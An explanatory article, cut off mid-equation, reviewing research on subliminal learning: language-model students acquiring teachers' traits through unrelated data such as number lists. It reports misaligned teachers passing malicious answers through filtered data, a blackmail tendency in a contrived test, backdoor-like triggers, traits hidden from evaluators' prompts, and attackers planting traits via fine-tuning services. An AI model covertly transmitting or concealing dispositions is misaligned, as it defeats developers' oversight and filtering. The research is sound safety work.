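# How behavioral traits pass from teacher to student models through distillation and shared initialization

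## What are teacher and student models, and what does it mean for them to share a starting point?

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of language models use it to transfer a skill from a large model to a small one, or to combine the skills of several models in one. A student can also pick up the teacher's traits, even if nobody intends it. Traits are stable tendencies in behavior, such as a favorite animal, a habit of refusing certain requests, or a readiness to blackmail someone in a test scenario. How much the student picks up may depend on whether the two models shared a starting point, which can refer to more than one stage in a language model's development.

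### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

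The weights start as random numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gives more probability to the tokens that come next in a text. The first and longest stage, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens and produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same kind of training to example prompts with good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes next. In this stage, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

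Few developers publish the whole training sequence, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a "midtraining" stage added 100 billion more, which the team had chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, then went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, preference tuning on 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and RL on roughly 100,000 prompts. For the model with 32 billion weights, the base stages took about 47 days, and the later stages, which turned the text predictor into an assistant, took about nine.

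During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. They can train several different models from the same checkpoint. The Olmo team made three kinds of model from one base: Think, which reasons at length before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which is trained without SFT.

Researchers in this field often change a model with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. The adapter adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$ in the network. If $W$ measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin side (the "rank") is 32, training adjusts about 262,000 new numbers instead of the original 16.8 million. Training fewer numbers can reduce performance. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning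 by 13% on competition mathematics after large-scale supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, with instructions on how the model should behave. It doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when the developer removes it. This makes it a convenient way to create a teacher with a trait. For example, a developer can instruct a model to love a certain animal, collect its answers, and train a student on those answers without the instruction.

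### Distillation and "dark knowledge"

The oldest reason to distill a large model is that it takes a lot of computation and memory to run, and a small model that imitates it well may be good enough. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to replace an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, with a single network that was practical to use.

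Their central observation was that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers are informative. An ordinary label for a photograph contains only the right answer, such as "BMW", but a trained network gives a probability to every category. For a photograph of a BMW, it gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times greater than the probability it gives "carrot". According to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, Hinton called this information "dark knowledge", by analogy with dark matter. The student learns it by training on the teacher's full set of probabilities, called "soft targets", instead of on the right answer alone.

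One obstacle is that a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one category, so the rest hardly affects training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened the probabilities. A network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each category and converts the scores into probabilities by

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution and brings the small probabilities up to a size from which a student can learn.

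Matching a larger network's soft targets made a small network much more accurate. On images of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors and the small one made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made only 74. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training material. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after the researchers corrected one number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits. In speech recognition, a network trained on only 3% of the data reached 44.5% accuracy with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft targets. The same network reached 58.9% when trained on all the data.

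In these experiments, the teachers passed on skill at the task, as the designers wanted. But in the experiment with the missing 3s, the student learned something that a person would not have found by looking at its training images.

### Three forms of distillation

Language models do this kind of classification at every token, with the whole vocabulary as the categories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher given the prompt "Name a sea animal" would answer "octopus" 40% of the time, "dolphin" 30%, "whale" 20% and "shark" 5%, with the remaining 5% spread across other answers. The untrained student would answer "shark" 50% of the time and "octopus" 5%.

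In hard-label distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher answers "octopus", the training example is the prompt plus that word. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for "octopus". If that probability is 0.05, the loss is $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0. The teacher's probabilities for "dolphin" and "whale" are not used. Because this method needs only the teacher's text, it works across companies. As Quanta Magazine points out, an outsider cannot read the probabilities inside a closed model but can ask it questions and train on the answers. Open models can be teachers in the same way. For Olmo 3 Think, the Allen Institute used reasoning and answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both from other developers.

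In soft-label distillation, the student's target is the whole distribution: 40% octopus, 30% dolphin, and so on down to the animals the teacher would almost never name. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at one position as

$$\ell = -\sum_{a} q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c)$$

where $c$ is the text so far, $q$ the teacher's probability for token $a$, and $\pi$ the student's. It is smallest when the two distributions agree. Google used this form for pretraining itself. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the students in that family learned from 256 tokens per position, sampled according to the teacher's probabilities from a vocabulary of 262,000.

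In on-policy distillation, the student writes all the text and is trained using the probabilities the teacher gives that text. Here the student answers "shark", which it gave a probability of 50% and the teacher gives 5%. The logarithm of that ratio, about 2.3, becomes a penalty, and training makes "shark" less likely. This version, which uses only the probabilities of the token the student chose, is the most common in earlier work, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). Other versions compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for a few tokens or for all of them.

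The student writes its own text because its mistakes lead to situations that the teacher's text never covers. A student that has only read the teacher's correct solutions has no guidance on how to continue after a mistake of its own, so its errors compound. In Thinking Machines' example, a small model treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The larger teacher penalizes the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from the earlier text. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with the older ones on small models and found gains about twice as large on summarization and arithmetic.

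On-policy distillation also takes less compute than RL. Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, a Chinese model family, in which RL brought a small model to 67.6% on a mathematics test in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800. Developers now use the method to combine models as well as to shrink them. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own SFT and RL, and then distilled them into one student.

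Training on many hard labels has a similar effect to training on soft labels. If the teacher names a sea animal a thousand times, its answers will include roughly 400 of "octopus", 300 of "dolphin" and 50 of "shark". Thinking Machines notes that training on all of these answers pushes the student toward the same distribution that soft labels would have given it directly. A large sample of answers therefore approximates the teacher's probabilities, even though one answer alone does not show them.

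### What two models can have in common

"Related" is a loose word for models, and much confusion comes from using it for several different things.

| What the two models share | Do they start from the same weights? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same random weights | Yes, before any training | Two small Pythia models that read the same texts in a different order, in the work of Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* |
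| The same pretrained base model | Yes, after pretraining | Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct |
| The same pretraining data | Not necessarily | The small and large T5 models that Agarwal and colleagues used as students and teacher |
| The same developer's fine-tuning data | Not necessarily | The 7-billion and 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo 3 Think |
| One trained on the other's outputs | Not necessarily | Olmo 3 Think and DeepSeek R1 |

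Teacher and student share an initialization when they begin training from identical weights, whether random or pretrained (the first two rows). These rows overlap because two models from the same base also share their initial random weights and pretraining data, so an experiment on such a pair cannot show which of these matters. Tang and colleagues therefore chose the Pythia models, which include versions that share random weights but not data order, and others that share data order but not random weights.

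Networks with the same design and training data turn out differently if they start from different random weights. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their starting weights, and averaging their predictions raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%. Averaging could not have helped if all ten had made the same mistakes.

A small model has fewer weights than a large one, so the two cannot share a full set. The classic use of distillation, training a small model from a large one, therefore normally happens without shared initialization. Shared initialization is common when a developer builds several models of the same size from a single base model.

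### Traits inside and outside the data

Some traits are visible in the text a student trains on. A teacher that reasons at length writes long answers, and a student that trains on them will reason at length too. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compares students of several teachers on identical prompts. Each student's typical reasoning length came close to its teacher's, but skill did not transfer in the same way. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the benchmark. Its student also reasoned at length but scored 19.7, the lowest of the students.

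Developers can remove a trait by deleting the training examples that show it, but this relies on the trait being visible in the text. The Olmo team, for example, deleted examples that mentioned other model developers, contained excessive Chinese characters, or reflected Chinese political values in their reasoning.

A trait can pass from teacher to student without showing in the training data. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, gave a small network thirteen outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. They trained the teacher to read digits with the first ten. The student started from the same random weights and learned to match only the three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified real digits with 55% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 10%. In Hinton's experiment,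 the teacher's probabilities referred to the missing 3s, but here neither the images nor the targets had anything to do with digits, so nobody could have predicted the result by inspecting the training data. Researchers call it subliminal learning when a student acquires a trait from data whose content is unrelated to that trait. This digit classifier is very different from a chatbot, and its accuracy varied between runs from 26% to 76%.

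A harmful disposition could pass from one model to the next without the developer noticing. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, by Google DeepMind researchers, already describes "hereditary traits" in Gemini, including blackmail in a contrived test. But if dispositions pass between related models, a weaker or earlier model that is easy to study may also provide evidence about a stronger one that is not. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT behaved much like the finished products on safety tests. The value of such evidence depends on which row of the table applies. A trait that comes from a developer's fine-tuning data may well appear in both its small and large models, but if a trait passes only between models with identical starting weights, finding it in one model would be little evidence about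 a model of another size.

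## Can a trait pass through data that never mentions it?

The original evidence for language models, as opposed to small digit classifiers, comes from an experiment that Alex Cloud and colleagues released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. Most later studies reuse their procedure with small changes, and several disagreements in the field depend on those changes.

### The owl experiment

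Cloud and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt telling the model that it loved owls. They then asked this teacher to continue short lists of numbers. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) quotes a typical request, which lists 796, 689 and 494 and asks for up to ten more numbers of no more than three digits. A program deleted every answer that contained anything but numbers in the requested format.

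The student was another copy of GPT-4.1, without the prompt about owls. The researchers fine-tuned it on the remaining requests and answers. Then they asked it to name its favorite animal, using 50 different wordings, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word."

Fine-tuning on lists of numbers can change a model's answers about animals even when the teacher has no preference. The researchers therefore trained a control student the same way on numbers from a teacher without a favorite. According to the Nature Asia press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student whose teacher had a favorite animal or tree named that favorite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student. Cloud's team had picked animals that the original model already tended to name, as Tang and colleagues explain, so the training strengthened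 an existing inclination.

Some accounts, such as Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, say the researchers fine-tuned the teacher to like owls instead of prompting it. Cloud's team found that the preference transferred with either method, but the method may affect how strongly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion weights. Students of a prompted teacher named cats 67.7% of the time on average over six runs, up from 2.0% before training. The student of a teacher fine-tuned on 400 example questions and answers named cats only 19.2% of the time.

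These students learned more than a habit of producing one word. Blank and colleagues report that a student that prefers cats never answers "cat" when asked for its least favorite animal. Feng found that students of owl-loving teachers mention owls when asked only for a short story. Speaking styles can also pass through numbers. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the student of a teacher with a "pirate" prompt described its typical day as plundering, drinking and map-reading, whereas the original model had mentioned answering questions and learning. Another student described a river in a haiku.

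Students still learned to prefer cats after Blank and colleagues had a language model look for numbers associated with cats and removed the examples it flagged. For instance, 9 might suggest a cat's nine lives, and 99, 97, 116 spells "cat" in a standard computer code for letters. The result is evidence against an explanation from Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who told Scientific American that references to the trait might have remained in the data after filtering. Cloud also told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers could not pick out the ones associated with a trait better than chance.

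A further test by Cloud's team makes a simple number code unlikely. If particular numbers stood for owls, shuffling all the numbers among the answers would preserve the code. Yet Tang and colleagues recount that shuffling sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller OpenAI model. These findings do not rule out every association that a network might detect, but a developer cannot filter out an association that neither people nor models can find.

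### Code, reasoning and misaligned teachers

Developers rarely distill models on lists of random numbers, so Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers that wrote computer code. Because a filter for digits doesn't work on code, they deleted every answer that contained the animal's name and then had a language model search for subtler references. The student again acquired the teacher's preference. Blank and colleagues reproduced the result using Qwen and a preference for cats. They also transferred a preference for tigers to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using ordinary prose that the teacher had paraphrased, with instructions to keep the meaning.

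Blank and colleagues also list chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes while working through a problem, among the outputs that can carry a trait. This version is the closest to current practice, since developers often train students on teachers' reasoning. Olmo 3 Think was trained this way, though its teachers did not share its base model.

Cloud and colleagues found that a harmful trait could pass in the same way as a fondness for owls. They collected number sequences from a misaligned teacher, here a model that gave malicious answers, and filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Scientific American reports that the student trained on the filtered data still gave more unethical and dangerous answers than it otherwise would have. Hughes (2026) takes its title, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, from one such answer.

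Students seem to acquire only part of a teacher's misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct among other models, students of misaligned teachers became more misaligned but did not reach their teachers' average rates. An aligned teacher could also undo a student's misalignment, even with the same kind of data that had caused it. So the teacher's disposition mattered more than the subject of the text. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) describe the misalignment in earlier experiments as modest and diffuse. The students behaved worse in general but did not take on a specific aim.

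Transfer between different models mostly failed. Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model, or separately fine-tuned versions of one base model. Blank and colleagues later found similar results. The numbers that made Qwen2.5-7B prefer cats changed the rate of cat preference by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes. Preferences for cats, dogs or tigers also failed to transfer through numbers in either direction between Qwen and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Tang and colleagues have since found exceptions among small base models.

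These failures are evidence against a hidden message in the ordinary sense, because a message about cats that any competent reader could decode should have reached the other Qwen models too. Cloud's team instead proposes that moving a student closer to its teacher in one respect also moves it closer in others, and supports this with a theorem about models that share an initialization.

### Adapter size and the system prompt

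*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* calls the effect "very brittle", because changing any one of many experimental variables can remove it. Cloud's team found strong and consistent transfer in OpenAI's models, but in Qwen2.5-7B it worked only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of these conditions, with about 10,000 experiments. The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma 3-4B. For each animal, a prompted teacher wrote 10,000 valid number sequences, and the researchers usually repeated this with six random seeds. They trained some students with low-rank adapters (LoRA) of different ranks and others by full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They then asked every student 50 questions, 100 times each.

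Transfer was usually strongest at a middle rank and weaker at lower or higher ranks, a pattern the researchers call an inverted U. The following figures show how often Qwen students named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
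| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 35.3% | 71.9% | 6.5% |

Cloud's team used only rank 8 for its open models. That rank is the best for transferring a preference for cats but far from the best for wolves or eagles, so the team missed some of the transfer. The effect vanished with full fine-tuning, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Gemma students also acquired preferences, but Llama 3.1 students acquired almost none. Results for trees and bands were noisier but followed a broadly similar pattern.

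The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. Qwen's default prompt reads "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." In the original setup, this text precedes the numbers during the student's training and the questions during its test. Nief and colleagues varied the two prompts separately, using the default text, a version that names ChatGPT and OpenAI, or an empty prompt. For wolves at rank 32, the students named the animal at these rates:

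| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

A student trained with the ChatGPT prompt named wolves almost every time under that prompt and almost never under Qwen's default prompt. Someone who tested it only with the default prompt would conclude it had learned nothing.

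The test prompt itself also seems to affect the answers. When tested with the ChatGPT prompt, students trained with the Qwen prompt and students trained with the empty prompt named wolves at nearly the same rate, 19.9% and 18.8%. The ChatGPT prompt may make "wolf" a more common answer, in which case the 19.9% could occur without any transfer. The study mainly compares students with the model before training. A control student for each pair of prompts would have shown whether the prompt alone explains the result.

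Matching prompts did not guarantee transfer either. For cats and owls, students trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt stayed near or below the original model's rate at every rank. Changing the name in the prompt to Claude raised the highest wolf rate from 50.4% to 75.8% but removed the effect for cats. Nief and colleagues conclude that prompts without a clear name tend to transfer weakly, although in their own results a prompt of nonsense sentences had almost no effect for wolves but produced a rate of 46.2% for eagles.

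### Why the prompt matters

Nief and colleagues traced this dependence to particular tokens. An adapter normally changes the network's calculations at every token, but they switched it on for only some tokens while the student wrote its answer. The student still showed most of its preference for cats or eagles when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and the preference almost disappeared when the adapter was active everywhere except there.

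The word "Qwen" came before every number sequence in training and before every question in the test. The numbers appeared only in training, and the question about animals appeared only in the test. A change in how the network processes the shared word can therefore help it predict the teacher's numbers and later affect its choice of animal.

The effect came mostly from the network's early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Earlier research found that these layers add facts about a name, such as who a person is, when the network processes it. Nief and colleagues suggest that training may use the same mechanism to attach the teacher's preference to "Qwen".

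Owl and wolf preferences can pass even with an empty system prompt. This explanation can still apply in those cases because a chat model's input also contains formatting markers that show where each turn begins and ends, and these are present in both training and testing. Switching on the adapter only at the markers reproduced the effect, and switching it off there removed it. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained and tested without the markers, placing only the prompt text before the data.

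The shared token triggers the preference, but the signal behind it can also work at other tokens. The researchers copied the output of the early feed-forward layers from a student with the preference into the original model, which was running with the ChatGPT prompt and no adapter. The original model then showed the preference, even when they inserted the copied values at many other tokens. It did not when they inserted the values at the last token before the answer, which suggests that later parts of the network must first process the signal.

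Nief and colleagues compare this result to research on backdoors, in which a model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. The fragility is only partly reassuring, because a student could show an inherited trait under the system prompt from its training but appear not to have it under an evaluator's prompt.

### The dispute over adapters and optimizers

Blank and colleagues also found that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adapters. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B all acquired preferences when trained with adapters, including the Llama model in which Nief and colleagues had seen almost no transfer. Full fine-tuning did not raise any model's preference rate above that of the original model.

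They added a second condition, concerning the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights. For each weight $\theta_i$, training calculates a gradient $g_i$, which shows how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient directly:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, g_i$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Adam, the usual choice for language models, is an adaptive optimizer, which means that it adjusts the step for each weight:

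$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m_i$ is a running average of the weight's gradients, $v_i$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 100 and another has a steady gradient of 0.01. SGD moves the first weight 10,000 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both about the same distance.

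Blank and colleagues found that the preference for cats transferred with Adam but not with plain SGD. SGD still failed after they adjusted its learning rate so that both methods fitted the numbers about equally well. They think a few adapter weights have very large gradients, which drown out the small, consistent signal from the teacher's trait. To test this, they froze the tenth of the weights that get the smallest steps under Adam and used one common scale for the rest. The student then acquired the preference. This supports their explanation and shows that transfer doesn't require a separate step size for every weight.

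Subliminal learning does not always need an adaptive optimizer, since other groups obtained transfer with plain SGD. Nief and colleagues found that SGD worked about as well on Qwen as AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Morgulis and Hewitt succeeded after searching for suitable settings. Tang and colleagues found that SGD transferred the trait at least as strongly as AdamW, but needed a learning rate several hundred times larger. Blank and colleagues report that they could not reproduce a concurrent positive result, so the failure in their own setup is still unexplained.

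The claim about adapters also depended on the learning rate. Feng first reproduced the inverted U for Qwen, using the same learning rate as Nief and colleagues at every rank. But under their scaling convention, smaller adapters need larger learning rates. When Feng tuned the rate for each rank and discarded students that had started to write nonsense, low ranks transferred the trait well, which showed that the left side of the inverted U had come from a poor choice of learning rate.

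Transfer at high ranks and with full fine-tuning depended on the amount of data. With 10,000 examples, rank 256 and full fine-tuning showed no transfer at any learning rate. With 250,000, every adapter rank transferred the trait, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew to 1 million examples. Repeating old examples could not replace adding new ones. At high ranks, 40 passes through the 10,000 examples helped less than two passes through 25,800 different ones.

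Feng also noticed that Blank and colleagues had generated their released number sequences using the same random seed for each of roughly 30,000 requests, which made the teacher's answers less varied than they should have been. Full fine-tuning seems to need varied data, so this may have made their negative result more likely. The repeated seed cannot fully explain that result, because Nief and colleagues varied their seeds and also found no transfer with full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples.

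Morgulis and Hewitt achieved transfer under full fine-tuning with only 10,000 examples by using a steering vector on the teacher instead of a system prompt. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal activations, and they trained theirs to produce the desired answer. Steered teachers passed on animal preferences in all four models tested, but prompted teachers did so in only one. Full fine-tuning with Adam can therefore transfer a trait from a small dataset if the teacher's signal is strong enough.

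Tang and colleagues compared both factors directly in Pythia-160M, a base model with 160 million weights. They fine-tuned one teacher to prefer dogs and another to prefer lions. They then trained each student on 10,000 number sequences from one teacher, either through an adapter or by updating all weights, and with either AdamW or plain SGD. They tried a range of learning rates for each combination and gave every student a matching control.

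Under full fine-tuning, the result was the opposite of what Blank and colleagues would predict. Neither preference transferred with AdamW at any of eight learning rates, while both transferred with plain SGD, though less strongly than with adapters. AdamW changed the model considerably, so the failure was not due to small steps.

However, the successful students were badly damaged. Their loss on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 units on the natural-logarithm scale, which means the probability they gave the correct next token fell, on average, by a factor of about 2.7 to 55. One of the five SGD students with a preference for dogs did no better on ordinary text than a model that ignores context and uses only how common each token is. The experiment shows that traits can transfer without adapters or Adam, but it is weak evidence that full fine-tuning with SGD would transfer them in practice,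 because no developer would release a model this damaged.

The studies gave their teachers traits in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare directly:

| Study | How the teacher got its trait | Adapter with Adam | Adapter with SGD | Full fine-tuning with Adam | Full fine-tuning with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | Yes, best at middle ranks | Yes | No | Not reported |
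| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feng | System prompt | Yes, at every rank | Not reported | Yes, with far more data | Not reported |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steering vector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with damage to the model |

### What "artifact" can mean

The inverted U can fairly be called an artifact of the experimental method, since its shape changed with the learning rate and the number of examples. But subliminal learning as a whole is not an artifact, because students have acquired traits through full fine-tuning in three separate studies, and the digit classifier did so with no adapter and with plain SGD.

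Four of the five studies support a narrower version of the claim by Nief and colleagues. With about 10,000 number sequences, Adam, and a teacher that has its trait from a prompt or from fine-tuning, small adapters transfer the trait and full fine-tuning does not. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the teacher's numbers either by learning the digit patterns directly or by adopting the preference that produced them. Adapters of certain sizes may make the second more likely.

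That explanation is incomplete, because small adapters are not always the most susceptible. Feng also tried a different form of training, in which the student learned from pairs of better and worse answers to ordinary questions. The pairs were those for which a prompt about owls strengthened the teacher's preference for the better answer. With this training, larger adapters transferred more of the preference for owls in stories.

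The effect could still occur outside the laboratory, even if it is an artifact. As Nief and colleagues point out, commercial fine-tuning services commonly use low-rank adapters, and an attacker might use such a service to plant a trait through innocent-looking data. Cloud's team got its strongest results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it used adapters.

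Large developers have the compute for full fine-tuning, but they also use far more than 10,000 examples. Olmo 3 Think was trained on 2.3 million SFT examples, more than the 1 million with which Feng obtained clear transfer. The comparison is loose, because all of Feng's examples in a given run were number sequences from one teacher with one strong preference, while a developer mixes many tasks and sources. Still, the fact that transfer needs more data under full fine-tuning gives little protection to developers who train on this much.

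Some negative results may also come from how researchers test for a trait. Most sample answers and count how often the animal appears, but common sampling settings never select very unlikely tokens. Feng followed one full fine-tuning run on 500,000 examples and measured the probability of "cat" directly. That probability rose steadily from the start, even though "cat" almost never appeared in the sampled answers during the first thousand training steps.

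## Why would imitation pull a student toward its teacher's traits?

The theorem by Cloud and colleagues assumes that a teacher and a student start from the same weights. The teacher gains a trait through one small training step, and the student then takes one small step toward matching the teacher's outputs, on inputs of any kind. According to the theorem, this step cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss that the teacher's training reduced. If the teacher learned to name owls, a student that imitates it on lists of numbers will get better at naming owls or, to a first approximation, stay the same.

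### The proof

Let $D$ be the change in the teacher's weights from the starting weights it shares with the student. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight, on the inputs used for imitation. When $D$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the untrained student's by about $JD$.

The student's loss is half the sum of the squared gaps between its outputs and the teacher's. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

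$$s = \eta J^\top J D$$

Here $J$ converts the teacher's change in weights into gaps between outputs, and $J^\top$ converts those gaps back into a change in the student's weights. To compare the two changes in weights, multiply their matching entries and add up the results. This sum, the inner product, is positive when the changes point partly in the same direction:

$$D \cdot s = \eta\, D^\top J^\top J D = \eta \lVert JD \rVert^2$$

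The last term is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. It is zero only when the teacher's shift has no first-order effect on its outputs for these inputs. If the teacher took one gradient step on its own loss, $D$ points in the direction that lowers that loss most steeply, and any small step whose inner product with $D$ is positive also lowers it. The argument does not depend on what the inputs are about.

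*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) extends the calculation to students that match probabilities. This puts another matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$, but the result still can't be negative.

### A model with two weights

Consider a model that multiplies two input numbers by two weights and adds the results. Teacher and student both start with weights $(0, 0)$, and training moves the teacher to $(1, 0.2)$. On the input $(0.5, 1)$ the teacher's output is $0.5 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.2 = 0.7$, while the student's is 0. In this model, $J$ is simply the input. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's step is

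$$s = 0.1 \times 0.7 \times (0.5,\ 1) = (0.035,\ 0.07)$$

and its inner product with the teacher's shift is $1 \times 0.035 + 0.2 \times 0.07 = 0.049$.

The teacher could have reached the weights $(1, 0.2)$ by one gradient step on an example with the input $(1, 0.2)$, because each step in this model moves the weights along the input. The student is never trained on that example, but its output there rises from 0 to 0.049. The theorem covers only what the teacher's training improved, so the student can move away from the teacher on other behaviors. On the input $(1, -1)$, for example, the teacher's output is 0.8, but the student's falls from 0 to −0.035.

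A student that starts at $(2, 0)$ instead outputs 1.0 on $(0.5, 1)$, so the gap is −0.3 and the step is $(-0.015, -0.03)$. The inner product of this step with the teacher's shift is −0.021. The student still moves nearer to the teacher's weights, but against the shift that produced the trait. Its output on $(1, 0.2)$ falls, although the teacher's training had raised it. The guarantee therefore depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights.

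### How a network learns digits from noise

Cloud's team also built the digit classifier, in which a student learns to read digits by matching three meaningless outputs on images of noise. In the version Kitkana and Arora used, the network has two hidden layers of 256 units each and thirteen outputs. The teacher trains on 50,000 labeled digits and the student on 60,000 noise images, for five passes each.

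The teacher's training ignores the three extra outputs, so the weights that lead directly into them keep their starting values. But the extra outputs depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. Learning to read digits changes those layers, which also changes the teacher's extra outputs on noise. To match them, the student has to change its own hidden layers. The weights that lead into its ten digit outputs stay at their starting values, which are close enough to the teacher's to work with the changed hidden layers.

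Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested this account on a smaller network with one hidden layer and 20 extra outputs. The student read digits with 75% accuracy after ordinary training on noise, and with 73% when they trained only the hidden layer. When they trained only the weights leading into the extra outputs, accuracy was 8%, no better than guessing. Accuracy was also at chance (10%) when teacher and student started from different random weights. But different starting weights do not always prevent transfer. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, obtained transfer with different hidden layers when the weights into the outputs matched.

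The theorem covers one training step, but the student in Kitkana and Arora's experiment takes about 300. So at every step they compared the gradient for matching the extra outputs with the gradient for the teacher's own loss on real digits. They measured the cosine between the two, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, the cosine was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075.

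That figure is small but not negligible, because two random directions in the space of the network's roughly 270,000 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.002, as often negative as positive. The steps leaned slightly but persistently toward reading digits, most strongly early in training, when the student's loss on digits fell fastest.

To find out whether the tilt caused the learning, Kitkana and Arora removed it. Whenever the imitation gradient $g$ pointed partly along the digit gradient $t$, they subtracted the shared part:

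$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\, t$$

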